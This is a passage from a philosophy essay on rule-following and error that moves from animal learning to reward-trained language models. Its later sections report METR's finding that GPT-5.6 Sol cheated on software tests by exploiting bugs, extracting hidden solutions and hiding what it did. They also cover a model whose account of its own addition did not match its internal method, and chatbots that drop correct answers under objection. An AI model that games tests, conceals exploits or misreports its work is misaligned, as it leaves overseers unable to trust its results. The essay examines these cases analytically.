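But suppose beating the family did help, because it left more food for everyone else. The guards were then doing what selection favoured, so on a function-based account they made no mistake, even if everyone in the tribe says that a good leaf is enough. The account allows for error, but what counts as an error depends on what explains survival, and that may differ from what counts as an error under the tribe's rule.

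Failing in a function is also different from breaking a rule. A heart that stops has failed in its function, but it has not broken a rule. When a hoverfly chases a bird, all its parts are working properly, so it isn't even malfunctioning. A man who sneaks into the hut without a leaf because he enjoys cheating may have a perfectly healthy brain, and he breaks the rule by doing what he set out to do.

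Millikan could say that the cheat frustrates one of the tribe's purposes, but not that he fails to achieve one of his own. She says similarly that if someone moves chess pieces in his own way, and neither he nor anyone else expects him to play as the others do, he isn't playing chess wrongly or doing anything else wrongly. Her account therefore works better for the guard who means to enforce the leaf rule and misjudges a leaf than for the man who rejects the rule. It is still useful against the collapse argument, because that argument is about the guard.

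A standard of error that comes from history also cannot apply to something without a history. Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, produces exact copies of the guards. The copies would swing their sticks at the same people, but they would have no ancestors and no training, so at first none of their blows could be a mistake. Philosophers usually discuss a single copy, called Swampman, and ask whether he can think about anything. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* resists Joe Levine's argument that he could think about watery substances, if not about water. Someone who finds it obvious that a copied guard has misjudged a leaf will see a serious problem for the theory. A defender can reply that we have never met such a guard and that our intuitions about him are weak evidence.

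### A rat learns to press a bar

Natural selection is slow, and most of the rules that people follow are recent. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the American philosopher Fred Dretske found a similar standard in what a single animal learns, and gave reinforcement the main part in the story. Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, explains the theory with a rat in a Skinner box, a cage in which pressing a bar can deliver food:

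1. The rat has an inner state, C, that occurs only when a light in the box is on. In Dretske's terms, C *indicates* that the light is on, as smoke indicates fire.
2. At first C has nothing to do with the bar. But pressing the bar brings food only when the light is on, so food follows the presses that the rat makes while C is present and not the others.
3. This reinforcement links C to pressing. From now on C makes the rat press the bar, and it does so because it indicated the light.
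4. C now has the *function* of indicating that the light is on. Dretske therefore says that C represents the light as being on, and that it is a belief, or at least the beginnings of one.

Suppose that after the training, sunlight glints off a tray and causes C while the light is off. The rat presses the bar and gets nothing. C has failed to do what the training recruited it to do, so it misrepresents the light. This error is possible because a thing can have a function and fail to perform it. Indication alone would not allow the error, because a state that occurs without the light does not indicate the light.

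Dretske thus uses reinforcement to separate how things are from how the rat takes them to be. The reinforcement account made today's punishment the standard for today's action. On Dretske's account, past rewards set the standard, so C can fail to meet it today whatever anyone does to the rat. But C is in error in the way a false belief is, because the rat is wrong about the light. Nothing in the account implies that the rat has broken a rule about when to press.

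Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, argues that Dretske's appeal to learning does not make misrepresentation possible. One difficulty is that if a glint of sunlight would also have caused C during training, C never indicated more than "light or glint", and the rat made no error that afternoon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes the general difficulty, which philosophers call the disjunction problem. If both dogs and blows to the head make someone think "dog", a causal theory has to explain why the thought is about dogs and not about dogs-or-blows-to-the-head.

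Dretske can reply that the laboratory had no windows, so C did indicate the light there. But the place where an animal learns may have no sharp boundary. Stich describes birds that learn to avoid foul-tasting monarch butterflies. Viceroy butterflies look the same but lack the substance that makes monarchs taste bad. Where there are no viceroys, the bird's inner state indicates that a monarch is present. Where both are common, it indicates only that a monarch or a viceroy is present. Suppose viceroys become gradually rarer from one end of a region to the other, and a bird in the middle avoids one of the few viceroys there. Stich sees no principled way to decide whether the bird has made a mistake.

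### Which condition did the training pick out?

Stich's other question remains even if the laboratory has no windows. When the experimenter closes a switch, the light comes on and a second switch connects the bar to the food dispenser. Throughout the training, C therefore occurs when the light is on, when both switches are closed and when pressing the bar will bring food. C indicates all three conditions, and the choice between them matters as soon as they no longer occur together.

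| After training, C occurs when | If C is for "the light is on" | If C is for "pressing will bring food" |
|---|---|---|
| The light is on and the dispenser works | Correct | Correct |
| The light is on but the dispenser has jammed | Correct | Mistaken |
| Sunlight glints and the dispenser is off | Mistaken | Mistaken |
| Sunlight glints, the bulb has blown and the dispenser works | Mistaken | Correct |

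Dretske knew about this problem. Some bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them towards water without oxygen, and a bar magnet can send them the wrong way. If the function of the tiny magnets is to find such water, the bacteria near the bar magnet are in error. If their function is to line up with the surrounding magnetic field, the tiny magnets are working perfectly. Feser (2010) reports that Dretske considered this indeterminacy of function a more serious difficulty than extending the theory beyond biological needs.

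One way to choose is to look at what an animal does with the state. Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, discusses monkeys that run into the trees when they hear one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. On his view, a call is true when the monkeys' response to it would help them survive, so the first call is about leopards. Pressing the bar helps the rat only when food comes, so on this view the right-hand column of the table is correct. Even then, Stich could ask whether C is about food in general or Rat Chow in particular. Richardson (1996), in *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics*, defends Dretske against Stich with a sharper analysis of function. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, concludes that Dretske's way of combining correlation with function fails, though he thinks it points towards a better theory.

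Punishment raises the same question. Stich imagines a dog, Fido, whose master beats him when drunk. The master also fumbles with the lock when drunk, and Fido has learned to hide in the basement when he hears it. Fido's inner state might be about the sound, the drunkenness or the beating he will get if he stays. Similarly, a man whom the guards have beaten at the hut may now stay outside when he has no leaf. If we choose as Papineau does, we ask when staying outside does him good. It does so when the guards would otherwise beat him, so his inner state is about beatings and not about leaves. He can then be mistaken only in the way that someone who makes a bad forecast is, which was Hart's complaint about predictive theories of obligation.

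### When the trainer rewards the wrong response

Suppose an old woman trains a new guard to admit people with hornbeam leaves. She shows him 100 leaves and feeds him each time he accepts one. But her eyesight is failing, and ten of the leaves are beech. By the end, both kinds of leaf produce an inner state, C, that makes him step aside.

We would say that the old woman made ten mistakes and taught the guard a faulty version of the rule. But on Dretske's account, the training recruited C because C indicated hornbeam or beech, so the guard is right whenever he accepts a beech leaf. The old woman's rewards cannot have been mistaken, because they helped to set the standard. The collapse argument therefore still applies to what she did during the training, though no longer to what the guard does today.

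Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, argues more generally that theories like Dretske's and Millikan's have difficulty allowing for errors that we make in the same way every time. For example, it could turn out that objects don't have the colours we see in them, in which case our experiences consistently misrepresent them. The guard's acceptance of beech leaves is an everyday example of this kind of error.

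Millikan can say more than Dretske about misleading lessons because she has a second standard to compare them with. Rats inherit a rule of avoiding anything that tastes like what they ate before falling ill. Suppose a rat eats soap and then falls ill with an unrelated infection. Millikan says that "Do not eat what tastes like soap" immediately becomes one of its biological purposes, since this follows from the inherited rule and the rat's experience. But rats have the inherited rule because it helped them avoid poison, and soap may not poison them. A rat that learned to avoid corn in this way might even starve. Its lesson would be correct by the inherited rule but would not help it avoid poison, which is the rule's purpose.

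But this second standard doesn't show that the old woman made a mistake. Millikan describes a circus poodle that has learned to ride a bicycle. Riding it is one of the poodle's biological purposes, because dogs inherit ways of learning whatever gets them their dinner. The guard also gets his dinner by accepting beech leaves, so his learning has served its purpose. It has failed only by the standard of what the old woman was trying to teach him.

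### Trainers who already know the rule

In Sellars's account, what the trainer is trying to teach matters a great deal. *Meaning as Functional Classification* (Sellars 1974) describes "pattern-governed behaviour", which shows a pattern without the learner intending it to. The pattern exists because reinforcement has selectively strengthened the tendency to conform to it and weakened the tendency to depart from it. A child learning to speak starts to say "This is red" when she sees red things, but at first she is only making noises that sound like words. Her parents, who know what the words are for, reason that children ought to respond to red things in this way, and that they themselves ought therefore to do whatever will probably bring this about.

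Sellars uses "ought" in two ways here. The rule for the child is an *ought-to-be*, a standard for how things should be, and the rule for her parents is an *ought-to-do*, a standard for how they should act. Someone ought to feel sorrow for a bereaved friend, although he can't decide to feel it. In the same way, the child's "This is red" can be correct or incorrect without being an action. If she says it of a brown cup, she has not disobeyed a rule, since she doesn't yet know of any. But the rule still helps explain what she says, because her parents had it in mind when they trained her.

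This avoids the regress about learning a first language, since the child can conform to rules before she understands them. She needn't consult them later either. Sellars imagines Jones, who says that all men are mortal, so no non-mortals are men. Smith instead reasons that he is entitled to make the first statement, that this entitles him to make the second, and that he will now make both. Only Jones is inferring one statement from the other, because Smith is reasoning about what he may say.

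The account also explains the old woman's mistakes. She meant to reward the guard for accepting hornbeam, and she can discover from the bark or the buds that ten of the leaves were beech. Her rewards for those leaves were wrong by a rule she grasped before she gave them. So Sellars can distinguish a correct response from one a trainer treats as correct, which Dretske could not do for responses during training.

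Training can supply a standard of error only because the trainer already follows a rule. A child learns from her parents, who learned from theirs. This history explains how a norm passes from one generation to the next, and how someone who grasps a rule can shape the behaviour of someone who doesn't, but not how anyone first came to grasp a rule.

Sellars compares training with the natural selection that produced the dances of bees. Selection needs no trainer, so it could have produced the first patterns. But no bee thinks that other bees ought to dance correctly, and if we say that a dance went wrong, we are again relying on Millikan's functions. One might look instead at what the trainers mean by "ought". *Sellars’ Metaethical Quasi-Realism*, by Klemick, defends an interpretation on which "ought" expresses collective intentions that come from a shared commitment to the general welfare.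 This may be true of parents, but creatures with such intentions are already very different from Haugeland's conformists. Gauker (2025) also complains that Sellars doesn't clearly explain the nature of the rule-governed moves on which his theory of meaning depends.

Perhaps there was no first trainer. Sellars denies that children learn language in layers, first to talk about things and then to talk about talk. They learn both together, imperfectly at first, until the parts fit. The same could have happened to a population over many generations, with each generation correcting the next a little more deliberately than its parents had corrected it. This history is plausible, but it leaves open what made an early, half-deliberate correction right or wrong.

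### Dispositions under good conditions

The old woman's grasp of the hornbeam rule also needs explaining. She is disposed to accept some leaves and reject others, and she makes mistakes in poor light. If the correct answer is whatever she would say under ideal conditions, as with the guards at noon, she can be mistaken only when conditions are less than ideal.

Paul Boghossian argued in *The Rule-Following Considerations* (1989) that nobody can specify the ideal conditions as this theory requires, without using notions such as meaning or correctness, which the theory is supposed to explain. Good light and sharp eyes are easy to describe, but what a person judges also depends on her other beliefs, and almost any belief could mislead her when combined with others. The old woman might reject a perfect hornbeam leaf because she believes that frost killed all the hornbeams, or that the man holding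 it is a conjuror. No list of such beliefs would be complete. We could require that she have no beliefs that mislead her about hornbeam leaves, but that would assume that her judgements are about hornbeam leaves.

*Covariance II* considers the theory that a mental word for cats means whatever reliably causes it, and points out that some things that aren't cats cause the word and some cats fail to cause it. Even a complete list of ideal conditions would have to rule out both kinds of failure.

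Millikan also refers to normal conditions, but for her these are the conditions in which a mechanism's ancestors succeeded, so we don't choose them by asking where the creature gets things right. If there is a history of selection, it determines whether to test the guards at noon or at an hour when they can smell the leaves, which we could not decide earlier.

Jared Warren defends dispositions differently in *Killing Kripkenstein's Monster* (2020). He thinks Kripke's arguments work only against an overly simple theory. A person who can't complete a huge sum may still have simple dispositions that together amount to following the rule for addition.

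When a person adds on paper, for example, she adds two digits in each column and perhaps a carried 1, so there are only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible cases. For 68 + 57, she adds 8 and 7, writes 5 and carries 1. She then adds 6, 5 and 1 to get 12, which gives 125. A disposition for each of the 200 cases, together with one for moving a column to the left, settles the sum of any two numbers, including numbers too long for her to read. To compute quus, she would first have to check whether either number was 57 or more, and she has no disposition to do that.

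This also makes room for some mistakes. Suppose she gets each column right 999 times in 1,000, and her slips are independent. In a sum with 2,000 columns, the probability that she makes no slip is 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 14 per cent, so she will probably give the wrong total. The way she usually handles each column still fixes the right total, which is therefore no longer the answer she is disposed to give.

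Error is harder to explain in the simple steps. The man who always forgets to carry does the same thing in every column, so his simple dispositions combine into a rule for adding without carrying, which he follows perfectly. To call him mistaken, we have to say that he should carry, and his own dispositions don't establish that. We could compare him with his neighbours or with his teacher's intentions, but both answers face the difficulties already discussed. The sceptic can also ask why moving left in the billionth column counts as the same step as moving left in the second. Warren's proposal makes progress by reducing the problem of error for complex rules to the problem for simple ones, but the problem for simple rules remains.

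### The sense that 42 comes next

Hannah Ginsborg thinks these theories leave out the learner's own view of what she is doing. In *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules* (2011), she considers a child who has learned to count in twos and says "42" after "40". Asked why, the child may be able to say only that 42 comes next. According to Ginsborg, the child can take "42" to be appropriate to what came before without having any rule in mind. Ginsborg calls this sense of appropriateness primitive normativity. A well-trained parrot might produce the same numbers without any sense that they were the right ones.

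On this view, someone means addition by "+" if she is disposed to give the sum and takes that answer to be appropriate, given how she has used the sign before. She needn't work out what is appropriate from a rule, so the regress of rules does not start. The child also has a practical attitude towards her own answer that does not consist in rewarding or punishing anyone.

But Wittgenstein's pupil also had a sense that his answer was appropriate when he wrote 1004. If that sense made the answer appropriate, he would be in the same position as the diarist. If the sense can be mistaken, something else must make 1002 the appropriate answer. Ginsborg does not try to explain appropriateness in non-normative terms, so she leaves room for a mistaken sense of what comes next without explaining what makes it mistaken.

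Ginsborg's account does describe the learner better than Dretske's. In Dretske's account, the rat presses the bar when C occurs, but it need not take pressing to be the right thing to do. A child with Ginsborg's sense of whether a response is right can notice her own mistake before anyone corrects her.

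## Does a system trained by reward follow rules?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are hard to place between Dretske's rat and Ginsborg's child. They can explain the rules of arithmetic and apologise for breaking them. But companies train them partly by rewarding them, much as the rat was trained, so a model may only be doing what was rewarded.

### Training on text and training by reward

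A language model is a neural network, a large system of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that determines how strongly one unit affects another. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, divide the training into two stages. In the first, engineers give the network text, often trillions of words, split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the token that came next in the text more probable. After "To be or not to", for example, "be" should get a high probability. The resulting model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it doesn't reliably do what people ask.

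In the second stage, engineers train the model on examples of good answers and then on people's judgements. People rank several answers to the same request, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check can replace these judgements by rewarding the right final number or a program that passes a set of tests.

The simplest method of this kind changes the weights *w* after each answer as follows:

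new *w* = old *w* + η (*r* − *b*) ∇ log *p*

Here *r* is the reward for the answer, *b* is the average reward for answers to that question, and η sets the size of the step. The last term is the direction of change in the weights that most quickly raises the logarithm of *p*, the answer's probability. So the step makes answers with above-average reward more probable and those with below-average reward less probable.

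Suppose a toy model has one weight for each of two possible answers to 68 + 57. It gives 125 with probability 0.6 and 115 with probability 0.4. A checker awards 1 for 125 and 0 for 115. If the model answers 125, one step with η = 1 raises the probability of that answer to about 0.67. If the checker's answer key mistakenly lists 115 and the model answers 115, the same formula raises the probability of 115 from 0.40 to about 0.58. The calculation does not depend on the actual sum of 68 and 57.

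Both rewards are positive reinforcement in Brandom's sense. If correctness consisted only of the checker's rewards, 115 would now be the correct answer. But the engineers will say that the answer key has a typing error. They can say this because they could add before they built the checker, just as the parents in Sellars's account could speak before they trained their child. So the collapse argument doesn't prevent us from describing this training properly. A reward can be mistaken because designers and users have a standard that does not consist of rewards. It is less clear whether the model has that standard too.

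### The runs that METR called cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consisted of over 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

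METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gives GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that counting them as successes raises the estimate to more than 270 hours. According to The Decoder, METR considers none of the estimates reliable.

The same complete recording of a model's attempts can give very different success rates, depending on how testers score them. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length. It solves 30 in the intended way, passes 40 by finding hidden answers and fails the other 30. Its success rate is 30 per cent if testers count the 40 as failures, 70 per cent if they count them as successes, and 50 per cent if they discard them, because 30 of the remaining 60 attempts succeeded.

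The 40 attempts passed the automatic tests, so a theorist who identified correctness with the score would have to call them correct. METR can call them failures because the tests are meant to show whether a model can do the programming, and a model can pass them without doing it. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI also acknowledges in its system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and risks, that the model sometimes cheated. The developer and the outside tester therefore agree that a run can pass the tests and still be a failure. Their accounts are not entirely independent, since OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but the company had no obvious reason to make its model look worse.

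The model may not share their standard. We ordinarily say that someone cheats if she breaks a rule that she knows applies to her. Haugeland thought that an ape could not misuse a stick. METR can avoid the question of whether the model knows the rule because it defines "cheating" for its own tasks. A model that covers its tracks may know the rule, but it could also have learned to hide its exploits because the ones that testers noticed earned no reward. It would then be like a man who stays out of the hut only when the guards are looking. We could test these explanations by changing the instructions, keeping the chance of detection the same, and seeing whether the model behaves differently.

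### Kripke's broken machine

Kripke thought that whether even a simple adding machine behaves correctly depends on its designers. He considers someone who answers the sceptic by building a machine and saying that by "+" she means whatever function it computes. If "the machine" is a written program, the sceptic can interpret its signs as instructions for quus. If it is a physical object, it will give only finitely many answers before it wears out.

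If a wire melts and an adding machine gives the wrong sum, we say that the machine has malfunctioned, even though the wire melts according to the same physical laws that govern the rest of the machine. According to Kripke, we call this a malfunction because the machine has departed from its designer's program. Another designer could have built an identical machine intending the wire to melt at that point, and hers would be working perfectly. So the machine's behaviour doesn't determine which function it computes, and anyone who says that it computes addition is relying on somebody's intentions.

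We learn less from the designers' intentions when the system is a language model, because nobody wrote the steps for adding into it. Engineers wrote the learning algorithm and chose the texts and rewards. They wanted the model to add correctly, so a wrong sum is a mistake by their standard. But when the model gets a sum wrong, the hardware has usually worked properly and every multiplication inside the network is correct. The designer of an adding machine can find the faulty step by comparing the machine with her diagram, but the designers of a language model have no diagram of how it adds.

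The training history might take the place of the diagram. Millière and Buckner point out that a learning process can give functions to a system's inner states, and so make errors possible, as it did for Dretske's rat.

Predicting text could plausibly give some of a model's states the function of tracking grammar, since a model that loses track of the subject will often predict the wrong verb. It is less obvious that it could also give them the function of tracking the world. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Mollo and Millière that the second stage of training can do this, because it keeps inner states that help the model produce factually accurate answers.

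This proposal has the same difficulty as Dretske's account of the guard who learned to accept beech leaves. If the people who rank the answers keep rewarding a kind of falsehood that they never recognise, the training selects states that help to produce it, so the falsehoods may not count as errors. Millière and Buckner mention that designers' intentions might also give some artificial systems their functions, which would make the falsehoods errors. But the model could then be judged by what its designers wanted or by what they rewarded. These two standards may conflict in the runs that METR called cheating.

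### Conforming to rules without following them

Some philosophers think neither standard could turn a language model into a rule-follower. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, agrees with the article he discusses that such models only conform to rules. Both works rely on Brandom. When adults correct a child, they treat her as having committed herself to something. Others may then challenge what she said, and she may have to defend it or take it back. Engineers also correct models, but Sambrotta thinks this only adjusts statistical patterns in the use of words. He concludes that a more skilful model would only simulate a speaker better.

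The appeal to statistics is the weaker part of this argument. Millière and Buckner call it a "redescription fallacy" to infer from a model's first training, which rewarded prediction, that the model can only predict tokens. The objective that shaped a system doesn't fully describe what the system does. Natural selection favoured people who had surviving children, but people can also do algebra. The second stage of a model's training also rewards more than probable sequences of words. The child in Sellars's account begins with only tendencies produced by reinforcement, so acquiring tendencies this way can't permanently disqualify a learner from following rules.

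The point about commitments is harder to answer. Schlangen (2022), in *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, distinguishes conforming to norms from participating in them. Suppose someone says "There is a tiger" when she has seen only a large tabby cat. A friend can object, and she can point to the stripes or argue about what counts as a tiger. Schlangen thinks a language user must be able to appeal to standards in this way when others challenge her.

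Schlangen argues that even an accurate system would have to negotiate the use of words such as "weed" with other speakers, because there is no single set of right answers for it to match. But he was writing in 2022, about systems that could hardly do this. Current chatbots will defend, qualify and withdraw a claim for as long as a user keeps arguing. Someone who judges them by such conversations alone now has much less reason to exclude them as rule followers.

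Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, excludes language models on other grounds. He argues that when a person talks with a model, only people enforce correctness, only people are accountable, and the model's words count for something only if people take them up. On his view, undertaking a commitment means having a position in a practice whose members assess one another, so that others can sanction the person who undertook it and she bears the consequences. He says that no behaviour could show that a system has such a position. He thinks even conventions that have emerged among interacting models become norms only if people treat them as norms. But he leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a position.

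This seems right about some statuses. A parrot cannot sentence anybody, however well it imitates a judge. But adding is different. Suppose the tribe refuses to listen to anyone from the unpopular family, never corrects them and never holds them to what they say. A girl from that family can still count the leaves in her basket, notice that she has skipped one and start again. She is following the rules for counting even though the others have denied her a position in their practice. Fenoglio could reply that her own family holds her to account. But then we should ask what she learned from them and can now do, which is partly a question about her abilities.

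Brandom's theory could even support a more generous conclusion. If the meaning of a word depends on which inferences are correct, a system that has learned only from text has had plenty of relevant material to learn from. When people rank its answers, they also assess its inferences. But if their agreement is what makes an answer right, this is the communal account again, which wrongly implies that nobody could have been wrong about the 528th digit of π for seventy years. If their rankings are only evidence of what is right, the model has been taught well, but we still don't know whether it follows the rules it was taught.

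### The case for saying that they do

Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, argues that people often disagree about language models because they start from different theories of meaning. He mentions Paul Grice's theory that a speaker means something by intending her hearers to recognise her intention, as well as theories like Dretske's, Millikan's and Brandom's. They lead to different results:

| Theory | What it requires | Position of a language model |
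|---|---|---|
| Grice | Intentions that hearers should recognise | Lacks them, according to Leighton |
| Dretske | Reliable causal links to the world | Disputed, because any links pass through human texts |
| Millikan | Biological functions | Lacks them, unless training can do the work of evolution |
| Brandom | A role in inference and social practice | Has much of the first but lacks responsibility |

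Leighton thinks we should not wait for philosophers to choose between these theories. A model's claim that Paris is the capital of France supports some inferences and rules out others, users rely on it, and the model adjusts when they correct it. He therefore calls language models "norm-sensitive", meaning that they track norms and adapt to them, but not "norm-responsible", since they can't own their commitments or bear the consequences. If we confuse the two, he warns, the companies that make and use models may escape blame for the harm they cause.

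His conclusion is about taking part in language, so it doesn't directly establish that models follow rules. Janović and Babič (2026), in *Use Theory of Meaning and Generative AI*, address this question by drawing on the philosopher Paul Horwich, and distinguish three cases. Someone follows a rule explicitly if she knows it is the right rule and applies it, and implicitly if she follows it without knowing that she does. A system follows a rule only apparently if it merely behaves as if it did. For Horwich, implicit rule-following requires that an "ideal law" govern how a speaker uses a word, even if interference sometimes makes her depart from it. Language models seem at first to meet this condition, since their training has built in the usual patterns of use.

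But the Earth also obeys a law as it orbits the Sun, so Horwich considered a further condition, that a rule-follower corrects herself by acting against her first inclination. Janović and Babič think that models do badly on this condition because they revise their output only when a user prompts them to. That generalisation is no longer safe, because developers now train many models to write out their reasoning before they answer, and these models often reject one of their own earlier steps without a prompt. Horwich also doubted that self-correction was necessary, and a bookkeeper who never makes a mistake does seem to be following the rules of addition.

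A better argument starts from the law-abiding driver who, unlike rusting iron, adjusts when she learns of a new speed limit. If a user tells a language model to write all dates with the month first, it will usually do so from then on, though its weights stay the same and nobody has rewarded it for obeying this instruction. If the user had asked for the day first, it would have done that instead. The model's behavior therefore depends systematically on the content of the rule, as the driver's does.

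The model's training determines how it interprets the instruction. But people also have to rely on their training at some point, or the regress of rules would never end. I think this is the best case for saying that language models follow some rules, and it doesn't require them to be responsible for anything. Its main weakness is that the sensitivity may not extend far beyond the kinds of example a model has encountered before.

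### Adding numbers with 35 digits

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, compare a model's training data to the finite past use of a word in Kripke's argument. A good test score adds more cases to this finite record, but it doesn't show which rule the model has learned.

Some small networks compute something surprisingly close to quus, the function Kripke invented. When engineers train them to add numbers up to a certain length, they get nearly every sum of that length right, but their accuracy collapses on longer numbers. Barman and colleagues tried six remedies from earlier work. Many helped with longer numbers, some a good deal, but none prevented the collapse. Such a network has never come closer to adding long numbers than the woman in Kripke's story would if she meant quus. We say that it adds badly because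 we know what its makers wanted, but judged by its dispositions alone, it makes no mistakes, and neither does the man who never carries.

For their main experiments, Barman and colleagues used ten language models whose weights are public. In one experiment, a model read a school problem in which Janet has 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. It had to write a general formula for the answer, in this case (*a* − *b* − *c*)*d*, and then apply its own formula to a problem with the same structure. In that problem, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, uses 89 for testing and 53 for calibration, and sells the rest for $17 each. The correct answer is $3,485.

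Over 214 pairs of problems, the models Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B did almost equally well when they solved the second problem directly, getting 91.6 and 90.2 per cent correct. When they had to use their own formulas, they got 86.9 and 72.0 per cent correct. The larger model wrote a correct formula for 191 problems. With the correct formula in front of it each time, it applied 181 of them correctly to the ordinary numbers, but only 90 when the researchers greatly extended the range of the numbers.

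In another experiment, the models had to apply a given rule for addition one digit at a time and write down every step. Only the length of the numbers varied, with 100 sums for each length. Qwen3-32B got 90 per cent of the sums right with five-digit numbers and 39 per cent with 35-digit numbers. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell from 82 per cent to 0.

Barman and colleagues expect a system that has learned a rule to get worse gradually, if at all. We can check this roughly, because adding 35-digit numbers takes seven times as many steps as adding five-digit ones. If a model gets each step right with the same probability, and its slips are independent, its accuracy on 35-digit numbers should be the seventh power of its accuracy on five-digit ones. For Qwen3-32B this gives 0.90⁷, or about 48 per cent, not far above the actual 39 per cent. For Llama it gives 0.82⁷, or about 25 per cent, but the actual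 figure was 0. Qwen3's results look roughly like those of someone who adds but occasionally slips. Llama seems to have used a method that worked for short numbers but not for long ones.

But only 24 of Qwen3's 90 correct sums with five digits came with a correct series of steps. In the other 66, the total was right but the written steps didn't carry out the rule properly. Its answers fit the rules of addition, and perhaps it followed some method for adding, but the evidence doesn't show that it followed the method it was meant to use. In a separate test with 500 geometry problems, the researchers stated the rule and asked for a yes or no answer. Most models often gave correct answers without sound working, although both of these Qwen3 models gave sound working for nearly all of their correct answers.

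These tests can distinguish between systems that would otherwise score alike. They can't answer Kripke's sceptic, for whom a sum with 35 digits is just one more case. Barman and colleagues also describe their experiments as narrow, and some of the school problems may have been in the training data. The models were well behind the best systems of 2026, so we can infer little from the scores about what those systems can do, but the difference between getting the right answer and using the rule applies to any model.

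### How a model adds 36 and 59

Researchers can also look for a rule inside the network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the total at roughly 92. Another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

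The finding shows that the model's explanation was not a reliable report of what it had done. The model had presumably learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, and learned to add in another way. It may still have been adding. If a person used the same two estimates on purpose, we would say that she had found a quick way to add. Wittgenstein argued that someone can know how to continue a series without having the formula in mind.

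Some later results are more favourable to models' reports about themselves. Fenoglio describes studies in which models trained to behave in a particular way could describe that behaviour when asked. Lindsey inserted the representation of a known concept into a model's internal activity and tested whether the model's reports changed accordingly. They sometimes did, but the ability was highly unreliable and depended on the context. The reasoning a model writes out before answering isn't reliable evidence either. Millière and Buckner cite work in which models did better after training on invalid or nonsensical reasoning.

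Internal evidence is most useful when researchers change part of the network and see how its behavior changes. Suppose a model reads a sentence with a singular subject and wrongly gives it a plural verb. Researchers can train a simple program to detect whether the model's internal state encodes a singular or a plural subject. If the program detects "plural", they can change only that part of the state. If the model then produces a singular verb, this is some evidence that it had misrepresented the subject. Millière and Buckner describe another network that learned to look up the values of variables in short computer programs. It first relied on shallow shortcuts and ended with a general procedure that worked for any variables and values.

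Findings like these can help with the gerrymandering objection. If no part of a network checks whether a number is 57 or more, we have reason to think it isn't computing quus, much as Warren argued about people. But they don't supply the standard of correctness. The researchers in the example called the verb wrong because they knew English grammar. If they had known only how the network worked, they could have said what changed the verb but not which verb was correct.

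### When the user objects

If a model makes claims, we can ask whether it stands by them. *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* (Muhammad, 2026) treats a short answer from Anthropic's model Claude, about whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, as a set of commitments. Muhammad asked the model to suppose that research had contradicted one of its optimistic premises. It remained coherent and could discuss revising its view, but he judged that it did not "cleanly own withdrawals". A single answer is weak evidence, and many people are no better at admitting that they have changed their minds.

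A person who withdraws a promise or a false claim may have to make amends for it. A company that uses a language model usually has to make amends on the model's behalf. Schlangen says that organisations must take responsibility for what their systems appear to commit themselves to, because the systems can't suffer the consequences. If institutions someday held a model itself to account in a way that mattered to it, that would be a reason to say that it could make commitments. But it wouldn't show that the model had added correctly or used the rule it was asked to use. The accountant who signs a company's books can lose her licence and the girl who counts leaves can't, but they may follow the same rule for adding.

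Self-correction bears on the difference between being wrong and being treated as wrong. If a model rejects one of its own steps, in practice it treats that step as wrong, as a child does when she rubs out a figure. But it may be responding to an actual error or to signs that somebody disapproves. Users often complain that chatbots give up correct answers as soon as someone objects.

An experiment could separate these responses. Suppose a model has given 100 correct answers and 100 incorrect ones, and a user objects to all 200 in the same words, without giving a reason. If the model withdraws 40 of the correct answers and 42 of the incorrect ones, the objections seem to explain nearly all the withdrawals. If it withdraws 5 correct answers and 80 incorrect ones, it must be sensitive to something besides the user's disapproval, which was the same for every answer.
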